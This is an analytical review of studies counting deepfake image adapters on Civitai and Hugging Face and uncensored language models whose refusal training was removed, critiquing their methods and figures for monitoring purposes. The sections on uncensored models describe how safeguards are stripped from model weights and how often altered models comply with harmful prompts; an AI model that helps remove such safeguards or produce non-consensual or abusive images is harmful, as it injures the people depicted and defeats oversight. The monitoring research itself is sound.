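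Outside investigators have found larger problems. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting 5,000 models of real people made without their consent. That is more than eleven times the 436 reports the company had counted across all models and subjects, although the two figures come from different dates. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the European Commission said in July 2026 that it was examining Bouchaud and Semenzin's findings about Spaces.

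It also takes some knowledge to recognise a harmful model. Cramer could test GPT-4chan because it had a demo. Disabling the demo was a reasonable precaution, but outsiders then had to download and run the model to check it, which few people will do just to write a complaint. If an adapter reproduces a person's face, the images it generates don't show whether she agreed to it. Hugging Face's rules do not explicitly forbid models of real people, so the person reporting has no clear rule to cite. The company's analysis found that a few active users did much of the reporting, so the reports partly reflect what those people know and care about.

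Reporting in public can also harm the person who reports. After criticising Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. On Hugging Face, reports about comments go to the moderation team, but an ordinary report about a model is public. A woman who found a model of herself would have to draw attention to it by reporting it publicly, or find the private way to report it.

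To report the model behind a fake nude, a victim would first need to know that the model existed. She usually sees only the image, which carries no reliable sign of the model or adapter that produced it. The person who made it may have used an app without knowing which model it ran. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, mentions uploads that can produce non-consensual material in its public guide *Hugging Face* and directs readers to the platform's reporting instructions. Those instructions start from the page of the repository being reported.

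## Image models made for sexual deepfakes, tracked across platforms

Victims can rarely trace a fake nude to the model that made it, but researchers can search for such models directly. People who upload image models generally want others to find them, so the name, tags and description often show what a model does or whom it depicts. A program can scan that text for tens of thousands of models without running any of them. Two large studies used this method to look for image models made for deepfakes and other banned content. Their totals differ widely because they counted different things.

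### Almost 35,000 models of real people

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute started with Civitai because its uploaders label their models with searchable tags, including one for celebrities. They collected all 34,439 models with that tag up to December 2024. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since Civitai launched in November 2022. Four in five were LoRA adapters. An initial check showed that nearly all of them were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of a particular person, usually named in the model's title.

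Hawkins and colleagues refer to all of these as deepfake models. They define a deepfake as a realistic synthetic image of an identifiable person made without that person's consent, whether or not it is sexual. They found no sign of consent in the descriptions they examined.

Not everyone depicted was a celebrity. Uploaders added an Instagram tag to 1,165 of the models, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some uploaders reported training an adapter on as few as 20 photographs, and many people have posted that many of themselves online.

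A fairly small group did most of the uploading. The models came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. A platform could therefore remove a large share of the models by banning a few dozen accounts. Tips on Civitai probably weren't the main motive, as they came to about $1,500 for all 34,439 models.

The study is often summarised as finding 35,000 deepfake models, 96 percent of them targeting women, but the 96 percent comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They dropped the least used and were left with 15,349. They then judged from each model's name and description whether it was meant to depict a real person. That gave 2,083 deepfake models, of which 2,008 depicted women. (The paper's separate totals for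 the two families add up to 2,081, which doesn't change the percentage.)

The sample left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads, so the figure applies only to the more popular models, but the full set shows a similar pattern. Of the 34,439 models, 6,883 had a tag for women and 99 had one for men. Among the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

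The number of new models rose sharply after August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, uploaders were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month to Civitai. In the hand-labelled sample, 44 percent of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai that month depicted real people. A monitor could reasonably expect a similar surge after the release of any better image model that is cheap to adapt.

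### How many were meant for sexual images?

The tags give only a partial answer. Uploaders added a suggestive tag to 4,998 of the celebrity models, or 14.5 percent, and a tag for pornographic performers to 2,975. Openly explicit tags were rare, and the two most obvious each appeared on fewer than a hundred models. Some models have several of these tags, so the figures can't be added together.

In the hand-labelled sample, Hawkins and colleagues also classed 257 of the deepfake models (about 12 percent) as sexual, in most cases because the person depicted had appeared in adult films.

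The true share could be higher. At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but not models that depicted them. An uploader could keep a model online by illustrating it with innocent pictures, and had good reason not to mention a sexual purpose. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders did this. But a suggestive tag doesn't prove that anyone planned to make abusive images, and some uploaders asked users in their descriptions not to make pornography. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any pictures, so they couldn't check what the models would produce.

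Maiberg, who had reported on Civitai since 2023, found better evidence of misuse by spending time in online groups that make non-consensual pornography. He saw members share links to Civitai's models of real people, run them on their own computers together with models of sexual acts also hosted on Civitai, and post the results on pornography sites, Telegram and social media. Their targets included streamers, little-known Instagram users and, in his words, "completely random, private people". His reporting doesn't show what share of the 14.9 million downloads led to abuse.

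In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) analyzed more than 40 million images and 230,000 models on Civitai. They, too, found a disproportionate rise in sexual content and in deepfakes of women.

Hugging Face hosted far fewer of these models than Civitai, with 197 in the hand-labelled sample compared with nearly 1,900. Its policy at the time barred content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented". Hawkins and colleagues took this to cover every model of a real person they found there. That reading is reasonable, but a moderator could also apply the clause only to pictures and text about someone, since a model file contains no picture of that person.

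### Civitai's two rule changes

On April 23, 2025, Civitai stopped people from earning money from models of real people and banned depictions of incest, self-harm, guns pointed at people, hypnosis or similar states, and fetishes involving bodily excretions, 404 Media reported.

The concessions did not satisfy Civitai's payment processor, which cut the site off. From May 23, users could no longer pay by credit card for memberships or for Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai announced its complete ban on models of real people the day before the cutoff. It also cited the EU's AI Act and said it was working on ways to verify consent so that some of these models might return.

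The US law that Civitai cited, the Take It Down Act, is narrower than the ban. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, after receiving a valid notice (Skadden, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*, 2025). Knowingly publishing such images is also a crime (Dupree, Hanlon and Laub, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*, 2026). An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a woman isn't an intimate image of her, so a notice from her probably wouldn't oblige a hub to delete it.

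The ban at least temporarily hindered the people it targeted. In one Telegram group that Maiberg followed, members urged each other to save models before they disappeared and complained that many were already gone. A prolific maker of abusive images wrote that the removals "really affect me". More than a hundred people had joined a project to archive Civitai's models, but one of them said many thousands could no longer be backed up.

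The 5,000 models of real people that 404 Media found on Hugging Face had all come from Civitai. That is about a seventh of the number of celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, though the two sets may not match exactly and other copies may have gone elsewhere. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), some of the models stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

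That summer, Civitai also removed Stability AI's core models from its own image generator because Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was prohibiting sexually explicit uses of its models from July 31. Civitai announced the removal in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). A licence change like this can immediately affect what a website offers, but it doesn't disable copies that people already have.

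### From 99 keywords to 23,947 models

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) extended the search to eight hubs and to every kind of content that hubs prohibit. The paper defines a "Monet" as an open image model that its maker has deliberately tailored to a harmful service and advertises for that service. General-purpose models don't count, however much harm they could do. The data run from October 2022 to the end of May 2026.

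The researchers first defined harm using the hubs' own rules, because laws differ too much between countries. Two experts read the policies of seven hubs, including Civitai, Hugging Face and ModelScope, and sorted everything that at least one hub banned or restricted into 10 categories and 17 subcategories. Their agreement was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and reaches 1 when two people always agree. The eighth hub, an archive site that indexes models from other platforms, had no content policy.

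From these rules, the researchers chose 99 keywords, about ten per category, and entered them into the hubs' search engines. They kept only full models and LoRA adapters, which left 42,906 candidates. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify whether each candidate generated images from text, based on its title, tags, description and sample pictures. For those that did, they ran GPT-5 on the same material again to identify which of the 17 harmful uses, if any, the uploader was advertising. At both stages, they kept only the judgements that GPT-5 gave the highest confidence score.

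Two experts checked a random sample of 500 entries at each stage.

| Stage | Entries left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, keeping full models and LoRA adapters | 42,906 | not tested | not tested |
| Models that generate images from text | 28,948 | 100% | about 90% |
| Models advertised for a harmful use | 23,947 | 88% | 94% |

Precision is the share of GPT-5's positive judgements that the experts agreed with. Recall is the share of the experts' positive cases that GPT-5 also found. If 88 percent precision applied evenly to whole models, about 2,800 of the 23,947 would have been included by mistake. The real number could differ because a model can have several labels, and GPT-5 may have been right about only some of them.

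Many of the mistakes came from GPT-5 misreading warnings. It classed one model as political misinformation when the uploader had discouraged using it for political manipulation. In another case, it took a copyright disclaimer as evidence of copyright infringement. These errors put uploaders who warn against misuse at a disadvantage to those who say nothing about it.

GPT-5 recognised 94 percent of the harmful uses, but only among image models that the search had already found. The previous stage had missed about a tenth of the image models, so the two stages together probably lost around 15 percent of the harmful ones that the search returned. Neither figure includes harmful models that the 99 keywords never brought up. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their total a lower bound.

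### Do the models do what they advertise?

Wang and colleagues went further than Hawkins and colleagues by generating pictures with the models. They sampled up to 11 flagged models from each of the 17 subcategories, 170 in all, and compared them with 18 of their base models. They gave every model the same 34 harmful requests, two per subcategory, from an existing safety benchmark. Another AI model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored each picture's harmfulness from 1 to 5.

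Across all requests, the flagged models scored 3.12, barely above the base models' 3.07. The flagged models' score rose to 3.42 on requests that matched their advertised purpose, and to 3.49 when the researchers also used the trigger words that uploaders supply to activate what an adapter has learned. Qwen's harmfulness scores agreed fairly well with those of two experts who rated 100 of the pictures, with a kappa of 0.75.

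The results support the claim that uploaders' descriptions are broadly truthful, but the effect is small and the comparison isn't entirely fair. The base models' score of 3.07 appears to be an average over all 34 requests, while the flagged models' 3.42 covers only the requests that matched each model's purpose. If those requests were more likely to produce harmful pictures from any model, they account for some of the gap. Comparing each flagged model with its own base on the same requests would have shown whether they did.

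The test also wasn't suited to deepfakes. Its three scores measured how closely a picture followed the request, how good it looked and how harmful it was, but not whether the face resembled a particular woman, which is the only ability an adapter trained on images of her adds.

The base models scored 3.07 before anyone tailored them, so much of the capacity for harm was already there. Three families of base models account for 73 percent of the 23,947 flagged entries. Kamachee and colleagues found evidence that how a base model is trained affects what people later build on it. On Civitai, they counted 37,075 adult-tagged models derived from the first generation of Stable Diffusion and only 186 derived from the second, whose training data Stability AI had filtered to remove adult pictures. Other changes between the versions may have contributed, and users may simply have preferred the first.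 Still, a monitor with limited time could learn a lot by checking which base models attract adult derivatives.

### What the total includes

Sexual content accounts for 76 percent of the flagged models, copyright infringement for 38 percent and violence for 4 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many models have more than one label. Only 935 entries, or 4 percent, have the label for real people's likenesses.

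| Part of the study's count | Entries |
|---|---|
| All flagged models | 23,947 |
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 |
| Copyright infringement | 9,065 |
| Realistic sexual content | 5,934 |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 |
| Entries outside the archive site | 15,629 |
| Entries not marked as copies from another hub | 14,187 |

The largest label, sexualised poses, covers material that is legal for adults in many countries. Only three of the seven hubs restrict it, and Civitai and Hugging Face are not among them. A model on Civitai that produces suggestive drawings of imaginary adults may therefore comply with every rule on the site, although Wang and colleagues describe the makers of these models as violating platform policies. They count such a model as harmful because another hub restricts these pictures.

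Copyright infringement breaks the rules of all seven hubs, but it is a different kind of harm from sexual deepfakes. Two of the three earliest models the researchers cite, both from October 2022, produce pictures in the style of Pokémon and Naruto. These models may give rights holders a legitimate complaint, but they don't endanger anyone.

Using the hubs' own rules as a definition means the list doesn't depend on the researchers' taste, and a hub can act on the listed models that break its own policy. But because the researchers combined all the rules, the strictest hub's rules determine what counts as harmful on the others. Reporting how many models broke the rules of the hub hosting them would have given a smaller and more useful number.

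Other evidence in the study suggests that most public use of the models is unremarkable. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used 216 of the flagged models. Most of the projects they could classify were general tools for building image workflows, demonstrations, training software or research. Only 15 were designed for harmful services, including a role-play program that combined an adult image model with an uncensored language model and had a 17-year-old among its characters. People who make abusive images privately have no reason to publish a GitHub project, so these figures don't show how they use the models.

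The 1,105 entries labelled as showing minors in sexual contexts are also serious, because sexual images of children are illegal in many countries even when they are artificial. GPT-5 assigned the label based on text and sample pictures, so some of these entries may be labelled wrongly. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. They also noted that Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material.

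The total also includes some models more than once, because Wang and colleagues counted each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, as a separate entry. An adapter with three versions, each copied to one other site, would add six entries. Removing every entry marked as a copy leaves 14,187, with versions still counted separately. This may remove too many, since the original of a copied model may have disappeared or been missed by the search.

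Counting copies separately makes sense for monitoring, because a hub has to find and remove each one. But the count of 23,947 doesn't measure how many distinct models people have made.

The study found 935 likeness models, far fewer than the 34,439 found by Hawkins and colleagues. Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025, a year before the Monet data end. The search methods also differed. Wang and colleagues searched with ten keywords for the category, whereas Hawkins and colleagues could download everything under one tag that uploaders routinely used. The difference therefore doesn't show that 97 percent of such models have gone.

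### Copies that outlast a ban

Wang and colleagues report that 9,760 of the flagged models (41 percent) are mirrors of models from other hubs. Of these, 8,318 are on the archive site, where every listing comes from somewhere else. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 entries (about 9 percent) are labeled as copied by the hub. That is a minimum, because users can upload copies without saying so.

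Makers also spread their models themselves. The descriptions of 2,093 flagged models link to the same model on another hub, most often Civitai, so if one platform removes such a model, its followers already know where else to find it.

The archive site grew suddenly when Civitai tightened its rules. More of the flagged models date from April 2025 than from any other month, and 62 percent of that month's models were on the archive site. Of those, 79 percent came from Civitai on April 24, the day after the policy announcement.

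Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of platform. The timing makes a connection very likely, but "migration" may be the wrong word. The archive collects models that others have published, and so many arrivals in one day suggest a bulk copy rather than many developers deciding to move. This would fit Maiberg's account of users who began saving Civitai's models when they heard about the pressure from payment companies. Uploaders also kept using Civitai, where the number of new flagged models barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

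Of the 8,318 archived models, 997, or 12 percent, had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. The paper's abstract gives this as 12 percent of all flagged models, but 997 is about 4 percent of the 23,947 flagged models. The researchers also count every disappearance as a ban. Some uploaders may have deleted their own models, so Civitai may have banned fewer.

The other 88 percent of the archived models were still available on their original platforms, so the archive matters most for the models that a hub has tried hardest to remove.

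The archive site lists models, but other companies store many of the files. Wang and colleagues followed its links to Hugging Face and found 3,820 model files in 942 repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. A third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each. Four in five had no model card or an empty one, and only 12 percent carried the "Not for All Audiences" label.

404 Media had used the same links in 2025 to find the 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face. Its reporter looked up Wagner and Cetinic's list of Civitai models on the archive site and followed the links to the copies. The archive keeps banned models in circulation, but its links are public, so a hub's moderators can use them to find the copies as easily as anyone else.

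With so few accounts involved, Hugging Face could review all 942 repositories by hand. As a more general solution, Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the files they remove. Computers can compare millions of hashes quickly, and an exact copy has the same hash as the original even if it has a new name and no description. An altered file has a different hash, so the method works best against the bulk copying that the study found. Hubs would also have to agree on which removals to share, which would be easier for sexual images of children or models of private individuals than for everything that any hub restricts.

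Some companies also run the flagged models for their customers, who then don't need to download anything. Two such services offered 3,930 of them. A company that runs a model can check the requests and the pictures, as Hugging Face could with Spaces. Wang and colleagues tested five existing safety mechanisms on six of the flagged models. The most widely available one reacted to 17 percent of attempts, and the best reacted to 96 percent. Every request in the test was harmful, so the results don't show how often these mechanisms would block harmless pictures.

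### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search finds a model only if its uploader has written something that matches, so it can miss many. On Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues found 621 flagged models by searching directly and 3,820 files by following the archive's links. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because a model can consist of several files. But a repository with no description and an uninformative name could hold hundreds of abusive adapters without matching any keyword.

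Some uploaders alter sensitive words to disguise them. The researchers found 66 such cases by reading the names of the flagged models. This count covers only models that were flagged, many of them probably because another part of the description revealed what they were for. GPT-5 also missed some names of real people that human readers easily recognised, including a Korean pop singer's.

Searching for vaguer words finds more models but gives weaker evidence that they are meant for abuse. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that often accompany abusive models, most of them common adjectives or nouns with innocent uses, and found more than 29,000 results. They acknowledge that no single word shows what a model is for, so a moderator who used this list would have to examine many harmless models of imaginary adults. The 99 keywords in the Monet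 study are more likely to miss abusive models, because they depend on uploaders being fairly open about what their models are for.

Enforcement also makes descriptions less informative. Before the ban in May 2025, a Civitai user with a model of an actress had good reason to put her name in the title and add the celebrity tag, and this open labelling allowed Hawkins and colleagues to count so many. Since the ban, the same title would get the model removed. A drop in openly labelled models could mean that people have stopped uploading them or that they have stopped labelling them, and it's impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

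Even before the ban, the text on a model's page didn't always describe the model. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had filled the model cards of 12 models with unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases. The developers could find stolen copies by searching for the phrases, which could also get those copies removed from hubs with stricter political rules.

Links are harder for uploaders to leave out, because anyone selling something has to tell customers where to go. Wang and colleagues connected flagged models that shared external links or referred to one another, and found 398 groups containing 5,090 models. The largest had 668 models on three hubs, nearly all of which linked to the same two documents, a form for ordering new models and a list of 914 completed orders. Two experts checked 100 of the groups and judged 96 to be real campaigns. A moderator who finds one abusive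 model could use its links and uploader account to look for others, including some whose descriptions reveal nothing. The researchers connected only models they had already flagged, so their study doesn't show how many new ones this would find.

Information about training data can also help, when uploaders give it. For 16 models of online content creators, the uploader had stated that the training pictures came from the person's own social media accounts. This doesn't prove that the person refused consent, but it gives a platform reason to ask whether they consented. Most uploaders give no such details. Only Hugging Face had a standard field for naming a training dataset, and only 26 of the flagged models there used it.

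Private individuals are the hardest to protect this way. Hawkins and colleagues searched for names on Google to decide whether a model depicted a real person, which works for an actress but not for a student with a common name. Maiberg doubted that automated systems could recognise a model of somebody who isn't well known. The uploader may give the model only a first name, and a moderator who doesn't know the woman in the sample pictures may be unable to tell whether she is real.

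## Uncensored language models: finding them and counting them

Image model pages usually have sample pictures for a moderator to look at, but language model pages have mostly text, and many uploaders write very little. Researchers looking for language models that will help with harmful requests have therefore turned to model family trees, which show the model an uploader started from and the data they used.

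People who monitor these platforms mostly look for uncensored models. Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba train their language models to refuse requests they consider harmful, then publish the weights. Other people can alter those weights so that the model no longer refuses, and upload the result for anyone to download. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a request worded to get past the refusals of an unaltered model.

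Uncensored models have multiplied partly because developers keep releasing capable models that others can alter. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that uploads of uncensored models tended to rise after major releases. Many of these models also run on an ordinary gaming PC, and altering them has become much easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that the work used to need a senior data scientist but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

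### Judging a model by its relatives

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to find uncensored models on Hugging Face without running every model there. They put the number of language models on the platform at over 700,000 in June 2024. Installing them one after another would take 13 years at ten minutes each.

Descriptions alone were not enough to identify uncensored models either. One model's page didn't indicate whether the model refused any requests, but it named the model and dataset the uploader had started from. Both were uncensored, so the researchers inferred that the new model was too. When they later ran it, it answered 93 percent of their harmful prompts.

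Lin and colleagues automated this reasoning and applied it to 17,104 language models. They found 15,732 of these by searching Hugging Face for 15 words that often accompany uncensored models. The rest came from searches for well-known model names, a directory's list of uncensored models, and the models behind some web services. The classifier flagged 11,598 models, about two thirds, a high share because the searches favoured uncensored models. Lin and colleagues describe the flagged models as coming from over 700,000, but the classifier examined only the 17,104.

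The researchers arranged the 17,104 models and 1,309 related datasets as a network, with an arrow from each item to whatever people had made from it. An arrow between two models can mean someone trained the first one further, merged it with others, compressed it, edited its weights or copied it. An arrow from a dataset to a model means the model was trained on that data. Arrows also connect datasets to each other, because people combine and filter them.

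Lin and colleagues then labelled part of the network: 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 ordinary ones and 171 datasets. They counted 89 of the datasets as uncensored, meaning that training on them tends to produce a model that refuses less. A neural network learned from these examples and labelled everything else. It started by converting each item's description and listed origins into 4,096 numbers. For each item *v*, it then combined the numbers of its neighbours:

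*h′*(*v*) = Σ α(*v*, *u*) · *W* · *h*(*u*), summed over every neighbour *u* of *v*

Here *h*(*u*) holds the numbers for neighbour *u*, and *W* is a grid of weights learned from the labelled examples. The attention score α(*v*, *u*) sets how much each neighbour counts, and the scores for all of *v*'s neighbours add up to one. Because the network learns these scores, it can give more weight to informative neighbours. The researchers call this use of neighbours guilt by association. A final step converts *h′*(*v*) into the probability that the item is uncensored.

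### How well the classifier worked

Lin and colleagues first tested the classifier on its own labelled examples, holding back a fifth at a time and training on the rest. For models, precision and recall were both about 98.9 percent. Keyword matching labelled 74 percent of the same models correctly, and a large language model that read the descriptions labelled 85 percent correctly.

This doesn't show how much the family tree contributed. A simpler method that spreads labels along the links scored 87 percent, so the links do carry information. But the study didn't test a classifier trained on the descriptions without the links, which might have come close to 98.9 percent. Removing the links to datasets lowered accuracy only from 98.85 to 98.32 percent, perhaps because few uploaders name their training data. Only 637 of the flagged models listed any.

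The labelled examples were also easier to classify than the rest of the network. Every uncensored model came from the directory's list or was tagged as uncensored, while every ordinary model came from an official organisation whose description mentioned safety training. A classifier could do well on these examples by distinguishing hobbyists from companies. Models that hobbyists have adapted for unrelated purposes are harder to classify, and the labelled set contained few or none of them.

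Some errors resembled those in the Monet study of image models. The classifier flagged Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with safety training, because its description warned about unpredictable output. It also labelled some uncensored items as ordinary because most related items were ordinary.

For the second check, Lin and colleagues randomly picked 48 flagged models to run, 12 for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, and added the models these had come from. This gave 106 models, 84 uncensored and 22 ordinary. They gave each model 55 harmful prompts and counted a response as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. The uncensored models answered 69 percent of the prompts and the ordinary ones 23 percent. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, two AI judges rated the uncensored models' responses above 4 on average and the ordinary models' below 2.

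The researchers concluded that all 84 models were uncensored. This was clearly true of the group, but the study sets no threshold for calling a single model uncensored, and the models still refused nearly a third of the prompts on average. The check also can't show how many uncensored models the classifier missed, because the 22 ordinary models were all parents of flagged models, not a random sample of the models it hadn't flagged.

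The same test does show which family links are informative:

| How someone made the flagged model | Prompts it answered | Prompts its parents answered |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing another model | 68% | 72% |
| Merging models | 66% | 62% |
| Further training | 78% | 21% |
| Editing the weights | 68% | 13% |

A compressed copy behaves much like its parent, so a monitor can safely label compressed copies of a known uncensored model as uncensored too. A merged model's behavior usually falls somewhere between that of its parents. Models made by further training or editing often come from an ordinary parent that refuses most harmful requests, so the monitor needs other evidence, such as the description, the dataset or a test.

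### What the 11,598 include

Three quarters of the flagged models (8,647) are compressed copies, which leaves 2,951 others. Some of these were never altered, so they are not uncensored models in the usual sense. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, following *Malla* (2024), an earlier study of criminal services by three of the same researchers. That definition includes models that never had safety training.

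This matters most for the download figures. The flagged models averaged 15,461 downloads each. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral published without any moderation mechanism. GPT-J, the ordinary model on which GPT-4chan is based, is also in the top ten. The top ten account for about 85 million downloads, nearly half the total implied by the average. Without them, the average falls to about 8,100. Fewer than 8 percent of the flagged models had more than 10,000 downloads, so 15,461 is far from typical.

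Only 1,916 of the models, or 16.5 percent, carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. Lin and colleagues treat these as the models that Hugging Face had identified as violating its policy. But the label isn't a good measure of enforcement, because uploaders can add it themselves and it marks sensitive content, which doesn't necessarily break a rule. The label is also missing from many pages where it would fit, since 3,446 of the models advertised adult role-play.

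Uploaders' descriptions and tags also showed what the models were for. The largest group, 5,056, advertised uncensored output in general, while 807 were for unrestricted coding and 413 for offensive security (techniques for breaking into computer systems). The researchers labelled every function on their list malicious, including medical advice and anatomy, which 390 models offered. That label is too broad, because a person asking about a drug overdose may have good reason to want a model that doesn't refuse.

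A third of the models (3,826) were also on at least one of five other hubs, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. The researchers searched for matching uploader and model names, so they would have missed renamed copies. They reported their findings to all the hubs. OpenCSG and WiseModel promised improvements, though WiseModel had only one of the models.

### Links to criminal services

Lin and colleagues then looked for services built on the flagged models. They started with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and narrowed them to 188 candidates. They identified the models behind 65 of these from settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. Of the 65, 52 used at least one flagged open model, and together those 52 used 98 different uncensored models.

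Most of the services offered sexual content. Adult role-play was offered by 37 and adult storytelling by eight, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers list all of these as cybercriminal activities, although sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. More seriously, 29 of the 37 role-play services included characters with which users could act out child sexual abuse. One role-play service with over 14,000 active users had renamed two uncensored models, which hid their origin.

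On GitHub, the researchers found 229 open-source applications that used uncensored models. They judged most benign and classed 14 as malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling. Of the 16,106 posts they collected from three underground forums, 32 were relevant. Twenty of these promoted services, and most of the others recommended models or explained how to set up a private alternative to a paid criminal chatbot. The posts named 61 models, but sellers may misstate what they are selling.

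This is good evidence that criminals use some uncensored models. But even if the 98 models behind web services and the 61 on the forums were all different, they would be only 1.4 percent of the 11,598. The true share may be higher, because a model running on someone's own computer leaves no trace for researchers to find. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosted models, so most use is probably private.

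A quarter of the 98 models had licences that prohibited commercial use, and the researchers unexpectedly found that 25 of the 52 services were violating these licences. A developer could take action over a violation even where the service itself was legal.

### Why the counts disagree

At least three other published counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face are lower than Lin and colleagues' 11,598, although all three are more recent.

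| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Number | Average downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models the classifier judged to lack safeguards | 11,598 | 15,461 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching 18 search terms | 8,608 | about 5,500 |
| Alice | March 2026 | Models tagged with the name of one method | over 4,800 | about 730 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered by that same method | over 6,000 | not given |

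Sokhansanj found about 3,000 fewer uncensored models than Lin and colleagues had counted ten weeks earlier. Most of the gap probably comes from the search terms. He mainly used words for removing safeguards, while Lin and colleagues also used terms for adult content, which returned more models. They then added unaltered models without safeguards to their list. Sokhansanj's search returned some false positives, because some of his words also describe ordinary models for interactive fiction. Nobody has compared the two lists model by model, so the size of each effect is unknown.

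His average, which excludes 837 repositories with no download figure, is about a third of Lin and colleagues'. The downloads he could track totaled 43.1 million, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Alice's number is lower mainly because it covers one method. The company's chief technology officer reported it in *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026). It leaves out models that were uncensored in another way or that lack the method's tag. NPR's figure, published on May 31, also covers a single method. The extra 1,200 or so could come from two months of growth or from a different search, but neither Alice nor NPR explains how it counted.

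NPR reported about 600 models altered this way in 2024, so the number has grown roughly tenfold. Lin and colleagues' data from July 2025 included 548 models made by this method, with compressed copies listed separately, and 1,620 made by further training. NPR cited research from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that found the method had overtaken the others by 2026. Sokhansanj saw growth slowing in the summer of 2025, before the easier tools caught on, so his count and Lin and colleagues' are probably both well out of date.

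Like the Monet total, each count includes copies as well as originals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies among its 12,360 repositories. Lin and colleagues' list has a fairly close number of models, 2,951, after removing compressed copies. Both studies therefore probably found distinct models in the low thousands.

Sokhansanj also found that a few accounts dominate, as they did among the uploaders of deepfake models. The 8,608 repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts, but five of them had 60.6 percent of the tracked downloads and 20 had 85.8 percent. (His abstract gives the first figure for the top 5 percent of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts and can't be right.)

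His figures for compressed copies are less reliable. He estimated that they made up nearly half of the repositories but only a tenth of downloads. He identified them by the repositories' labels, which he warned are often missing. In his data, GGUF files, the most common compressed format, have 2.76 million downloads. But the largest account alone has 9.2 million, and all seven of its models that he tested were GGUF copies.

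### Does the label predict behaviour?

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts. He wrote the prompts with the help of an AI model and avoided well-known test sets, in case people had used those to train the altered models. GPT-5 classified the responses, and he compared its classifications with his own for 300 of them. The two agreed on whether the tested model had complied in 99.7 percent of cases.

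On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the prompts and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. Model size made no consistent difference, and one altered model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of several much larger ones. About 3 percent of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the alterations had not made them incoherent.

Compliance varied considerably around these averages. The standard deviation was 11.4 percentage points among the altered models, and those based on Meta's Llama were among the least compliant. One unaltered model, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, complied with 39 percent of the prompts, while the other four complied with 18 percent or less. An uploader's claim that a model is uncensored is therefore a good clue, but it doesn't establish how often the model will comply, and the lack of such a claim doesn't guarantee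 that a model will refuse.

Orr's report tested six models on 110 harmful prompts. One, which its maker had trained to drop its restrictions, still refused 42.7 percent of the prompts. The other five, ordinary models with safety training, refused 94.2 percent. After Alice altered those five, they complied with 98.0 percent. That result shows what the method can do, but Alice did not test the 4,800 models that other people had uploaded, and some of their makers may have been less successful.

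| Test | Uncensored models | Harmful prompts they answered | Ordinary models | Harmful prompts they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 84 | 69% | 22 | 23% |
| Sokhansanj | 20 | 80% | 5 | 19% |
| Orr | 1 | 57% | 5 | 6% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance while Orr counted them as refusals. Lin and colleagues looked only for refusal phrases, so an off-topic reply counted as an answer. The AI judges also differed in quality. One of the two that Lin and colleagues used to score harmfulness was Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with Sokhansanj on only 68 percent of responses when he tried it as a judge of compliance.

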